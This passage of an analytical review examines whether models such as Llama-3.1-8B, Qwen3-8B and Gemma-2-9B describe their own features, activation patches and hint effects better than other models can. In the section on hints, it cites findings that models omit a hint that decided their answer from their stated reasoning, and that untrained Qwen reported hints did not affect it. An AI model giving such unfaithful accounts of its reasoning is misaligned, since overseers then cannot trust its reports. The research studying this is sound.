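The 27% figure is a little generous to the explainer because it excludes rarely firing features. The researchers also count these as explainer errors in their detailed breakdown, but list them separately because so few examples exist. The explainer works from the vector and never sees examples, so it isn't obvious that rarity excuses these errors. Counting both groups, the explainer was wrong in about 45% of the cases. The audit also covers only the worst scores, so it doesn't measure how often the explainer got a top score by repeating a bad label. The researchers report no similar audit for Qwen.

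Bad reference labels would usually hide part of a real self-advantage. If 20% of the labels were so wrong that neither model could match them, both would score 0 on those features, and a true lead of 7.4 points on the others would shrink to 5.9 overall. Bad labels could create a false lead if Llama were better than Qwen at predicting the labeller's mistakes, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Llama also leads on the simulator score, and that comparison doesn't depend on the reference labels.

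### How far a person agreed with the judge

The judge's reliability is separate from the quality of the labels. To test this reliability, Li and colleagues arranged 200 outputs, with their reference labels, in 100 pairs. One person who had not seen them before decided which output in each pair better matched its reference label, or called a tie. The researchers then compared these choices with the judge's scores.

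The reported agreement of 81.25% includes partial credit. For example, if the person called a tie and the judge's two scores differed by 0.25, the pair counted as 0.75 of an agreement. The person and the judge made the same choice in 64 pairs and preferred opposite outputs in only 3. In the other 33, one called a tie and the other preferred one of the outputs.

This is probably good enough for comparing averages, because small, random mistakes mostly cancel out over 1,550 features and any general leniency should help both explainers equally. It would be a weak basis for trusting the score of a single description. The check also doesn't show whether the labels themselves are true, since the person, like the judge, was comparing outputs with labels.

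### Can a self-explainer beat the labels it learned from?

The self-explainer scored 45.1 with the simulator, and the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3. At face value, Llama's descriptions of its own features were better than the labels it was trained on. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels.

The 1.8-point gap may not be statistically significant. The two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so if they were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.1 and fall short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. Both scores are for the same features, so comparing them feature by feature could be a more sensitive test. A cautious reading is that the self-explainer was at least about as good as the labels.

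A model can describe features more accurately than its training labels do. Suppose that 1,000 features respond to place names and 200 of them have labels that are wrong in different ways. The explainer can lower its loss by learning what most place-name vectors have in common, and it may then describe a new place-name feature correctly even if that feature's own label is wrong. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than many of the points.

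They also ran an independent check on Llama Scope features and Neuronpedia labels, using two tests. In generation scoring, a model writes text to match a description, and the score is the share of texts that activate the feature. In detection scoring, a model reads the description and decides which of several new passages activate the feature. Their method produced six candidate descriptions for each feature by varying the size of the inserted vector, so they also tried each label together with five paraphrases to make the comparison fairer.

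| Source of the description | Generation score | Detection score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter that rescales and shifts the vector | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| The same adapter with a low-rank addition | 44.6% | 0.722 |
| Neuronpedia label | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Neuronpedia label and five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 |

The trained adapters clearly beat the labels at generation, even after paraphrasing, but the better adapter only tied with them at detection. A precise description may help in writing new examples but miss some of the cases in which the feature fires. Among 3,243 features, Pepper and colleagues found 87 (fewer than 3%) for which every version of the label failed on all ten texts while one of their own descriptions succeeded on all ten. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B and a different set of SAEs and labels, the adapters beat the labels on both tests.

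An explainer doesn't need privileged access to do better than the labels it was trained on, since any explainer that learns from many noisy labels can average out some of their mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B, a different model from the one being explained, also did better than the labels when it described the smaller Llama's features, scoring 45.2 with the simulator and the better-prepared projection. Even human-written labels aren't hard to beat on this metric. When Choi and colleagues had a model write many descriptions of each neuron (a single unit inside a layer) and kept the one with the best simulator score, the results averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human descriptions. Neuronpedia's labels weren't selected this way, which left other explainers more room to improve on them.

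## Do models predict interventions on themselves better than other models do?

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict what happens when a researcher changes a model's activations or input. Each model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did. But in the activation experiment, a model predicting effects on itself without receiving the activation still did better than the other model did with it. At least part of a model's advantage in predicting itself must therefore come from something other than reading its own activations well.

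The correct answer in these tasks is whatever the target model does when the researchers run the experiment, and a simple text comparison can score a prediction. Unlike feature descriptions, these tasks therefore don't depend on another model's labels.

### Patching Rome into Paris

The activation patching experiments use pairs of sentences, such as the earlier pair about Paris and Rome, from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. After each sentence, the researchers add the same instruction to answer with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown", so that the possible answers are few and clearly different.

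1. Run the target on the Rome prompt and record its activations.
2. Choose a token position, such as that of "Rome", and a block of neighbouring layers. Llama's 32 layers form four blocks of eight, and Qwen's 36 form four blocks of nine.
3. Average the recorded activations at that position over the block.
4. Run the target on the Paris prompt, but put this average in place of the activation at the same position in every layer of the block. Record the answer.

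If $x$ is the Paris prompt, $x'$ the Rome prompt, $t$ the position and $B$ the block of layers, then

$$v = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell \in B} h_{\ell,t}(x'), \qquad h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow v \quad \text{for every } \ell \in B.$$

Because of the averaging, a single vector describes the whole intervention, so the explainer can receive it in place of a word, as it does with a feature. The explainer also receives the Paris prompt, the layer numbers and the token, but not the Rome prompt, so it must infer from $v$ that the other city was Rome.

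Its reply has to state whether the output would change and name the answer. If the patched target answers Italy, the correct reply is that the output would change to Italy. If the patch has no effect, the correct reply is that the output would remain unchanged from France.

Patching a token other than the city can also change the answer. For example, the word "Italy" appears among the options in both prompts, but its activation differs between them because attention has already brought in information about Paris or Rome.

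### Why the outcomes had to be balanced

Most patches don't change the answer, but patches at a few combinations of token and layer always do. If the researchers had used every patch, an explainer could have scored very well without using the vector, by learning which positions matter and answering "unchanged" everywhere else. They therefore selected roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged outcomes and limited how many examples came from any one position.

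Llama's test set is almost perfectly balanced overall, with 2,843 changed outcomes and 2,757 unchanged ones. It is much less balanced at particular positions. The researchers' counts give the following shares of changed outcomes:

| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the subject ("Paris") | 94% | 80% | 72% | 27% |
| A word in "is the capital of" | 57% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
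| The option that was the original answer ("France") | 67% | 95% | 54% | 7% |
| Any other option | 38% | 26% | 58% | 48% |

These shares come from selected examples, so they don't show how often a random patch works. But the pattern makes sense, because if a patch replaces "Paris" in the early layers, the rest of the network looks up the capital for a different city. By the last eight layers, the model has probably moved the information it needs to other positions.

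An explainer could exploit these differences without reading any vector. If it always predicted the outcome that was more common in training for that kind of token and block of layers, it would be right on about 75% of Llama's test cases. If it could not tell which option was the target's original answer, it would still be right on about 69%.

### Each model predicts its own results better

Li and colleagues report three scores. Exact match requires both parts of the reply to be right. Content match checks only the named answer. The third score is for the changed-or-unchanged part, and it averages the F1 scores of the two outcomes. For the outcome "changed",

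$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the changes that the explainer correctly predicted, $FP$ counts the changes it predicted that didn't happen, and $FN$ counts the changes it missed. On an evenly split test, always giving the same reply scores about 33 on this average, and guessing at random scores about 50. The position rule for Llama, in the version that scored 75% accuracy, gets about 74.

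| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Changed or unchanged (F1) | Content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

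On exact match, Qwen's self-advantage is 9.9 points and Llama's is 6.9. The standard errors are 0.4 with Qwen as the target and 0.7 with Llama, so neither advantage is likely to be due to chance. Because both models have an advantage on themselves, it is harder to attribute the result to one of them being the better explainer.

The large gains from training are less informative. Before training, the models did worse on the changed-or-unchanged part than they would have by always giving the same answer, so they could barely do the task. Any model would have improved a great deal by learning what the question meant and how to answer it, and the cross-trained explainers did improve that much.

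The scores are also low for practical use. A predictor that knew Llama's normal answer to every prompt and always said it would stay unchanged would score 49.2% on exact match, slightly above trained Llama's 48.6%, though it would never predict a change. A researcher who wants to know what a patch does can run it, so the experiment's value is as a test of what models can learn about themselves.

Qwen's lead is similar for predicting whether its output changes (6.3 points) and what the answer is (5.6 points). Llama's lead is larger for what the answer is (7.0 points) than for whether its output changes (2.4 points). Most of Llama's advantage is therefore in predicting its own answer, which doesn't obviously require information about its internals.

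### The self-explainer leads even without the activation

To find out which parts of the input the self-explainers were using, Li and colleagues trained new versions with one part missing. Removing the layer numbers or the token made little difference:

| Input to the self-explainer | Qwen on itself, exact match | Llama on itself, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| No layer numbers | 65.0 | 49.7 |
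| No token | 63.9 | 47.3 |
| No activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |

This is probably because the activation already contains this information. The researchers trained Llama to identify which token and layers a vector came from, given the vector and the text, and it was right 98.7% of the time. Layer numbers mattered little in the feature task too. About three-quarters of the tokens in the descriptions stayed the same when the researchers left the number out or gave a wrong one.

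Removing the activation lowered the scores only slightly. Qwen lost 4.1 points, and its lead over Llama, which still received Qwen's activation, fell from 9.9 points to 5.8. Llama's lead fell by 3.4 points, from 6.9 to 3.5.

The remaining points can't come from reading the vector well, since there was no vector to read. They therefore can't be explained by the most natural account of the self-advantage on features, which is that Llama's weights suit Llama's vectors better than Qwen's weights do. That account could still be true of features and explain part of the lead here.

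Without the activation, the self-explainer still had the prompt, the token and the layer numbers. It may have used these for little more than the position rule when predicting whether Llama's output would change, since it scored 73.9 on that part and the rule alone scored 74. Qwen could learn the same rule from the same training examples, so the rule doesn't explain why the self-explainer was ahead. Without the activation, the self-explainer was slightly behind Qwen on that part, 73.9 to 75.1, and ahead only on naming the answer, 50.8 to 47.6.

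When a patch does nothing, the explainer has to know what the target normally says in order to name the answer. With Paris, this is easy for any model. With a less familiar subject, the target may get the fact wrong, and a copy of the target that reads the same prompt is likely to make the same mistake. A different model is more likely to give the right answer or make a different mistake. This would be the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed for predicting answers, even though the task was meant to be about internals.

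That explanation fits Llama's scores, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They could, for example, have told both explainers the target's normal answer and measured how much of the lead remained. The explanation fits Qwen's scores less well. Without the activation, Qwen beat Llama both at predicting whether Qwen's output would change (76.5 to 73.9) and at naming the answer. The detailed counts by position cover only Llama, so it isn't clear how well a position rule would do for Qwen.

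### The missing comparison

Li and colleagues removed the activation only from the self-explainers, so we don't know how much it helped the cross-trained explainers.

Let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be the self-explainer's scores with and without the activation, and let $O_1$ and $O_0$ be the outsider's. The full lead is then

$$S_1 - O_1 = (S_0 - O_0) + \big[(S_1 - S_0) - (O_1 - O_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the self-explainer's advantage over the other model when neither receives the activation. The second is how much more the self-explainer gains than the other model from receiving it. With Qwen as the target, $S_1$ is 64.0, $S_0$ is 59.9 and $O_1$ is 54.1, but $O_0$ is unknown.

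The measured scores don't show how much of Qwen's lead comes from reading its activation better, because they don't include Llama's score without that activation. If Llama would also have scored 54.1 without it, the activation didn't help Llama, and Qwen's better use of it accounts for 4.1 points of the lead. If Llama would have scored 50.0, both models gained 4.1 points from the activation, and none of the lead comes from Qwen reading it better.

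It is also possible that Qwen's activation lowered Llama's score, and that Llama would have scored 56 without it. Better use of the activation would then account for 6 points of the lead. So the part of the lead that comes from reading activations could be more or less than 4.1 points. It is safer to conclude that being the same model helps even without an activation, unless receiving one lowered Llama's score by 5.8 points or more.

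In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) called for benchmarks and experimental controls to establish whether researchers can learn anything about how a model operates from methods that put its activations into words. One such control would be an outsider model that isn't given the activation, and this would require only one more training run for each target.

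### Would the answer change without the hint?

The input ablation task, which involves no activations, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The researchers added a hint to each question that pointed to one of the four options at random. They ran the target with and without the hint, then asked the explainer how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed.

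Suppose the question asks for the largest planet, Jupiter is option C, and the hint is "The answer is B". If the target chooses B with the hint and C without it, the correct reply is that the output would change to C. If the target chooses C both times, the correct reply is that the output would stay C. The explainer sees the question with the hint, so it has to predict what the target would do without it.

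The design follows work by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models often don't mention a hint in their written reasoning even when it determined their answer. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether training could make a model report the hint's effect correctly.

They again wanted enough changed and unchanged outcomes, so they worded the hint differently for each target. They told Qwen that the answer was, for example, B. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama trained for chat, that B had been the answer to a previous, unrelated question. The task therefore differed between the two targets, but both explainers had the same task for any given target.

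| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Changed or unchanged (F1) | Content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

Qwen's self-advantage on exact match is 25.3 points, far more than on activation patching, although neither explainer received anything from inside the target. Llama's is 7.1 points. In predicting whether the answer changes, Llama leads Qwen by only 2.9 F1 points. Llama's score has a standard error of 1.1, and if Qwen's is similar, the lead is just under two standard errors of the difference. As with patching, Llama's advantage is clearer on what the answer is than on whether it changes.

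A large self-advantage is not surprising here, because self-simulation could work on this task too. A copy of Qwen could compare its own answers with and without the hint. Llama has to learn from examples how easily a hint changes Qwen's answer, and it also has to know which option Qwen would choose without the hint. A weaker model may get this wrong because it can't answer the exam question. The result is good evidence that a model can be trained to report a hint's influence on it, but weaker evidence that it does so by inspecting its internal state.

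Untrained models were poor at this. In an earlier version of the experiment, untrained Qwen predicted in only 0.4% of cases that its answer would change. It named the right answer in 91.0% of the cases where the hint made no difference, but in only 14.3% of the cases where it did. It was in effect reporting that hints didn't affect it, much like the models that left hints out of their reasoning.

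That earlier version also gave a very different result for Llama. Its hint to Llama was just "Hint: B", and the exact-match scores were:

| Target | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as explainer | Qwen3-8B as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 62.7 |

Qwen predicted Llama 14.9 points better than Llama predicted itself. Li and colleagues still saw a form of privileged access in these results, because each explainer predicted itself better than it predicted the other model. But that comparison uses two different targets, and one may be easier to predict.

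More likely, Llama never learned the task. Its trained version scored slightly below the untrained version's 21.0 on exact match and named the right option 24.9% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among the four. In the later version, Llama did learn the task, and its lead appeared.

The new hint may have helped, but it can't be the only reason the scores changed, because Qwen's score on itself rose from 62.7 to 83.4 between the two versions even though the wording of its hint stayed the same. Until someone identifies what else made the difference, Llama's 7.1-point lead is the least secure of the four. Results elsewhere are also inconsistent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier findings with hints as mixed, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent self-advantage on related tasks.

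## Could explainer skill or training data account for the difference?

A model might explain itself better than another model can because it is better at explaining models in general, or because the training data suits it better. General skill can't account for the results on activation patching and input ablation, because Llama and Qwen each predict their own outcomes better than the other model does. It could still account for much of the self-explainer's lead on features, where the researchers never fully swapped the models' roles. The data explanation is harder to assess, because both explainers receive the same examples but one has more to learn from them.

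### Taking skill out of the score

The simplified model from the answer-prediction experiments also works here. It splits the score $S_{e,t}$ of explainer $e$ on target $t$ into three parts:

$$S_{e,t} = a_e + d_t + \begin{cases} b & \text{if } e = t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_e$ is the explainer's skill, $d_t$ is how easy the target is to predict, and $b$ is a bonus for explaining itself.

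A two-by-two design, in which each of two models explains both, makes skill and ease cancel, as they did for answers. For Qwen (Q) and Llama (L), with the explainer's letter first,

$$b = \frac{S_{QQ} + S_{LL} - S_{LQ} - S_{QL}}{2}.$$

Li and colleagues' exact-match scores give

$$b_{\text{patching}} = \frac{64.0 + 48.6 - 54.1 - 41.7}{2} = 8.4, \qquad b_{\text{ablation}} = \frac{83.4 + 63.8 - 58.1 - 56.7}{2} = 16.2.$$

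The same scores also show how far apart the two models are in skill and in ease of prediction:

| Task | Bonus for self-prediction | Qwen's extra skill as explainer | Qwen's extra ease as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 8.4 | 1.5 | 13.9 |
| Input ablation, later version | 16.2 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| Input ablation, earlier version | 16.6 | 31.5 | 13.0 |

On patching, Qwen scored 64.0 on itself and Llama scored 48.6 on itself, mainly because Qwen is easier to predict. Llama also scored higher on Qwen than Qwen did on Llama. Explainer skill accounts for only 1.5 points of the 15.4-point difference, and the model being explained accounts for the rest, so the difference doesn't show that Qwen has much better self-knowledge.

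If the errors in the four scores are independent, the standard error of the bonus is about 0.6 points for patching and 1.2 points for the later input ablation. These standard errors account only for variation from the choice of test cases. Retraining the explainers with a different random seed could also shift the scores by an unknown amount.

If explainer skill were the whole explanation, the same model would explain both targets better. In activation patching and the later input ablation, each model instead explains itself better than the other model does. This argument against skill holds even if the three parts don't simply add together. The size of the bonus does depend on them adding together, so 8.4 and 16.2 are rough estimates.

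### Where the estimate could go wrong

The earlier input ablation experiment shows how the formula can mislead. Qwen beat Llama on both targets there, yet the bonus comes out at 16.6 points, almost the same as in the later version. Subtracting that bonus from Llama's score on itself leaves only 1.6, while blind guessing would get about 12.5, since a reply combines one of two verdicts with one of four letters. More likely, Llama gained little from being the target because it had barely learned the task, while Qwen gained a great deal. The formula averages the two models' bonuses, so it can't show that they differ.

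The later version leaves a similar doubt. Qwen outscored Llama by 25.3 points at explaining Qwen, and Llama outscored Qwen by 7.1 at explaining Llama. Qwen could be 9.1 points more skilled, with each model getting a 16.2-point bonus for explaining itself, or the two could be equally skilled, with bonuses of 25.3 for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama. The four scores fit both explanations. A third model would bring the total to nine scores, enough to estimate a separate bonus for each model and still check whether the effects of a explainer's skill and a target's ease of explanation are additive.

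The hints are another problem because Li and colleagues worded them differently for the two targets. The formula removes the effect of the wording only if the wording makes the task harder by the same amount for both explainers. Suppose the hint about "the previous, unrelated question", which they used with Llama as the target, lowered Qwen's score by six points more than Llama's. The formula would then overstate the bonus by three points. The patching experiment has no hints, so its smaller bonus is easier to interpret.

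All of these estimates also come from one pair of models, and that pair doesn't always show the bonus. *Would this change your answer?* reports no self-advantage in either direction between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a broader prediction task.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence from a wider range of models. It compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. It measures how much each explanation helps a predictor model, from yet another family, to predict the first model's behaviour. Self-explanations helped more in every family, even when the outside explainers were stronger. If skill decided the outcome, the stronger models' explanations should have helped more. However, the models were explaining their answers, so the result doesn't show that models are better at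 describing their own features.

### The feature comparison is missing a cell

For features, no pair of models has a full set of scores, with each model explaining both its own features and the other's. Li and colleagues had Qwen explain Llama's features but had no model explain Qwen's. They also had Llama explain the features of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, but report no score for Gemma explaining Llama's.

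The Gemma experiment is still informative. It also included Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a version of the same model that Google trained further to follow instructions. The judge's scores on Gemma-2-9B's features were:

| Method | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, trained | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained (self-explainer) | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 33.1 |
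| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained (SelfIE) | 24.1 |

Gemma beat Llama by 9.0 points on its own features, more than Llama's 5.9-point lead over Qwen. Llama barely beat the nearest-neighbour lookups, so it seems to have learned little about Gemma's features beyond which ones resemble each other.

If skill alone explained both leads, Gemma would have to be a better explainer than Llama, and Llama a better one than Qwen. Gemma should then describe Llama's features better than Llama does. With $x$ for the score that Gemma would get on Llama's features, the formula gives

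$$b = \frac{76.2 + 43.5 - 34.5 - x}{2} = \frac{85.2 - x}{2}.$$

The bonus would be zero only if Gemma scored 85.2 on Llama's features, about eight points above any explainer's best score on them. If Gemma matched Qwen's 70.3, the bonus would be about 7.5. Skill alone therefore looks like an unlikely explanation, but the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the parts of a score add together. Llama scored 76.2 on one target and 34.5 on the other, and a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on both.

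### Why the sibling's win matters

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B described the base model's features better than the base model did, by 13.7 points. Strictly speaking, this contradicts the privileged access hypothesis, since another model with the same training was the better explainer. Li and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made the model slightly less similar to the base model but gave it abilities that mattered more.

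The result also implies a minimum difference in skill between the two Gemma models. The sibling can't match the target better than the target matches itself, so its bonus should be no larger than the self-explainer's. On the same additive assumptions, the sibling's skill must therefore be worth at least 13.7 points more than the self-explainer's. A skill difference that large could account for the base model's entire 9.0-point lead over Llama, with no bonus for self-explanation.

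However, the sibling began as a copy of the target and kept its architecture, its tokenizer and most of what it had learned. Its better result shows that a model other than the exact target can be the best explainer, but not that an unrelated model with more skill would do equally well.

It is also unclear what the extra skill is. The Gemma experiment has only judge scores, so the sibling may have understood the features better or may have been better at writing phrases like the reference labels. The second explanation is plausible because, on Llama's features, Llama's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.9 points higher than the self-explainer with the judge but 2.4 points lower with the simulator.

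Size seems to have mattered less than instruction tuning. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B, but even its better version got a judge score of 74.1 on the smaller model's features, 2.1 points below the self-explainer. This comparison can't rule out skill as the cause of the difference either, because a larger model isn't necessarily more skilled at this task.

### Overlap in the training data

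Both explainers train on the same labelled examples, so the self-explainer's training data can't contain more facts about the target, or more accurate ones, than the other explainer's. The researchers held out the test labels, so a high score can't come from memorising them.

The held-out split doesn't remove near-duplicates. An SAE may contain several features for almost the same thing. Because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, a feature for city names at layer 12 may also have very similar features at layers 11 and 13. The training set could easily have included a near-duplicate of any held-out feature. Binder and colleagues used a stricter split for answers, testing on entirely different kinds of prompt from those in training.

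The lookup baselines measure how much near-duplicates help. On Llama's features, searching every layer instead of only the feature's own layer raised the lookup's judge score by 4.6 points, so similar features at other layers help. Both trained explainers still did far better than either lookup.

But the Llama explainer may have been better able to use these near-duplicates than the Qwen explainer. Llama receives every vector unchanged, so similar vectors from layers 11 and 12 stay similar. Qwen receives them through a separate projection for each layer, and these projections start out random, so at first the same vector from two layers would reach Qwen as two unrelated vectors. Qwen has to learn from the labels that they mean the same thing. If it never fully learns this, some of Llama's 5.9-point lead could come from better use of near-duplicates. The lookup's 4.6 points show that other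 layers contain useful information, though a trained explainer might gain more or less from it.

Labels can also overlap in wording, and the held-out split doesn't stop an explainer from raising its judge score by learning to write like Neuronpedia. The lookup provides a check because, without any training, it returns real labels that are already in the right style. An explainer that beats it must be doing more than imitating that style.

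Llama could still have learned Neuronpedia's style more easily than Qwen did. Llama's lead on the simulator score counts against this as the main explanation, and so does the fact that it did worse than Gemma when both were trained to describe Gemma's features. If skill at writing such labels were enough, Llama should have described Gemma's features well too.

Neither the split nor the lookup controls for the text on which the models were originally trained. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen3-8B on about 36 trillion in 119 languages. A model's features depend partly on its training text, which is identical for a copy of the model. This could help the copy recognise what a feature stands for and, in the patching task, repeat the target's factual mistakes.

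Similar training text alone did not make a Llama model better than Qwen at describing the target's features. Llama-3.1-70B has similar training to the target but a different architecture, and when it had to learn its projection from scratch, it scored 63.9 with the judge, below Qwen's 70.3. Llama-3-8B, which has very similar training and the same architecture, described the features about as well as the target did.

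That second comparison is not quite fair to the larger model, because Li and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which allowed only a low-rank change to the random projection, whereas they could adjust every parameter in Qwen's. A cleaner test would use two models with the same architecture and training text but different random starting weights. If each model explained the other as well as itself, shared text and architecture would account for the lead, but if each explained itself better, the weights would have to matter.

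### A higher ceiling or faster learning?

To see how the lead depends on the amount of data, Li and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on subsets of Llama's labelled features. The smallest amount for which they give figures is 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set. Llama had by then reached 71% of its final judge score and Qwen only 35% of its own. Multiplying these shares by the final scores gives approximate scores at that point:

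| Method | Share of final score | Approximate score with 0.8% of the data | Score with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (self-explainer) | 71% | 54 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 25 | 70.3 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 55% | 32 | 58.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 55% | 30 | 53.9 |

Llama's lead over Qwen was about 29 points with little data and 5.9 points with the full training set. With 1,024 examples per layer, Llama matched a same-layer lookup that used the full training set, which had about 125 times as many labels. Qwen did worse than a lookup that used the same small set.

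Part of Llama's early lead over Qwen existed before training, which can make Llama look like a faster learner. Llama scored 40.1 before any training, and the first 1,024 examples per layer added only about 14 points. After training on the same examples, Qwen still scored about 15 points below untrained Llama.

The shrinking lead suggests that much of the difference is in how much data each model needs, but it doesn't show whether Qwen would eventually catch up. The full training set already contains about 128,000 features per layer, nearly all the features in these SAEs, so training Qwen on ten times as many would have required features from other SAEs.

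Bad labels also limit how high any explainer can score. Even if Llama still understood its features much better, it would reach that limit first, and the judge's scores could converge as other models caught up. Llama may therefore be capable of better explanations than the other models, but these curves can't establish that.

The results for answers look more like a ceiling, since GPT-4o stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. The explainers received only text, so no projection was involved. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* suggests that on broad tasks a self-advantage may appear only with more data, once both models have learned the target's general habits. This would reverse the pattern for features, so more data won't necessarily shrink every self-advantage.

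### What counts as equal data?

Qwen has a harder problem than Llama even when both are given the same labelled features. Qwen needs a projection of about 16.8 million numbers for each of the 31 layers in the data, so it has about 520 million random numbers to adjust before it can make good use of the vectors, while Llama has none.

This matters most when there are few examples. An activation has 4,096 dimensions, and 1,024 vectors can cover at most a quarter of them. If a held-out feature points partly in a direction the training vectors didn't cover, Qwen's projection has had no examples to learn how to handle that part. Llama can pass the whole vector to layers that already process vectors like it. This shortage should largely disappear with 128,000 examples per layer, and most of Llama's lead did disappear at that size.

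In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Li counts needing fewer examples as a real benefit of privileged access and part of what such access means. In Li's view, an outside explainer has to learn how the target's representations line up with its own, and it may also have to approximate mechanisms that the target could reuse. This position is reasonable if the aim is to get good descriptions from few expensive labels. With 32,000 labelled features in total, the self-explainer is clearly the better choice, whatever the reason.

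A comparison meant to test whether Llama can learn something about itself that Qwen can't should separate learning the projection from learning to explain. Fitting the projection to ordinary activations in advance does this without feature labels. When Li and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-70B, its judge score rose by 10.2 points. But this gives the outsider extra data of another kind and takes extra computation, so the two explainers would no longer have equal resources in every sense.

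Researchers could also give the self-explainer the same handicap by scrambling Llama's vectors with a fixed random rotation, which loses no information, and making Llama learn a projection to undo it. If Llama then learned as slowly as Qwen, its early lead would mostly be due to Qwen having to learn to read the vectors. If Llama still learned faster, being the same model would have to help in some other way.

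Pepper and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by training adapters for a frozen model. Their unrestricted map, the same size as one of Qwen's projections, overfitted when they trained it on SAE features, meaning it fit the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Qwen had to learn 31 maps of that size.

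## Does the difference come from shared internal representations or a shared tokenizer?

Much of the self-explainer's lead on features probably comes from shared internal representations. A shared tokenizer probably matters less, but nobody has tested its effect separately. The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, and it counts somewhat against the privileged access hypothesis. They trained Llama-3-8B, the version before Llama-3.1-8B, to describe the newer model's features. It scored 77.0 with the judge, and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2. Each score has a standard error of 0.9, so this is a tie. The two models also tied on full activations (49.3 and 49.7) and on activation differences (32.4 and 32.0).

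If a model explained its features well only because they were its own, Llama-3-8B should have done worse. The main difference between the two models is that Meta trained the newer one further on longer texts and more languages.

### How similar the explainers are to the target

Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. They measured this resemblance in two ways. The first runs the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ and the target $\mathcal{M}$ on the same text and compares their activations at the same layer and token:

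$$s_{\text{dot}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,t}\left[\langle h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t}(x),\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}(x)\rangle\right].$$

They report the result as a percentage, which only makes sense if they first scaled the activations to a common length. The second measure takes a feature $v$ of the target and the passages on which it fires most strongly, and correlates its strength in the two models:

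$$s_{\text{feature}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x|v}\left[\text{corr}_t\left(\langle h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle,\ \langle h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle\right)\right].$$

For the city feature, this means checking whether the same direction is also strong on "Tokyo" and "Paris" inside Llama-3-8B. The target's similarity to itself is 100% by definition.

| Explainer | Dot product | Feature pattern | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations | Activation differences |
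|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (self-explainer) | 100% | 100% | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 93.7% | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 88.6% | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 21.5% | 54.3% | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

On full activations, models more similar to the target always score higher. This order holds less closely on held-out features, where the instruction-tuned model has the highest judge score and the 70B model matches the target on the simulator score. Similarity also doesn't fully explain the Gemma result, in which the instruction-tuned model beat the target's own copy by 13.7 points.

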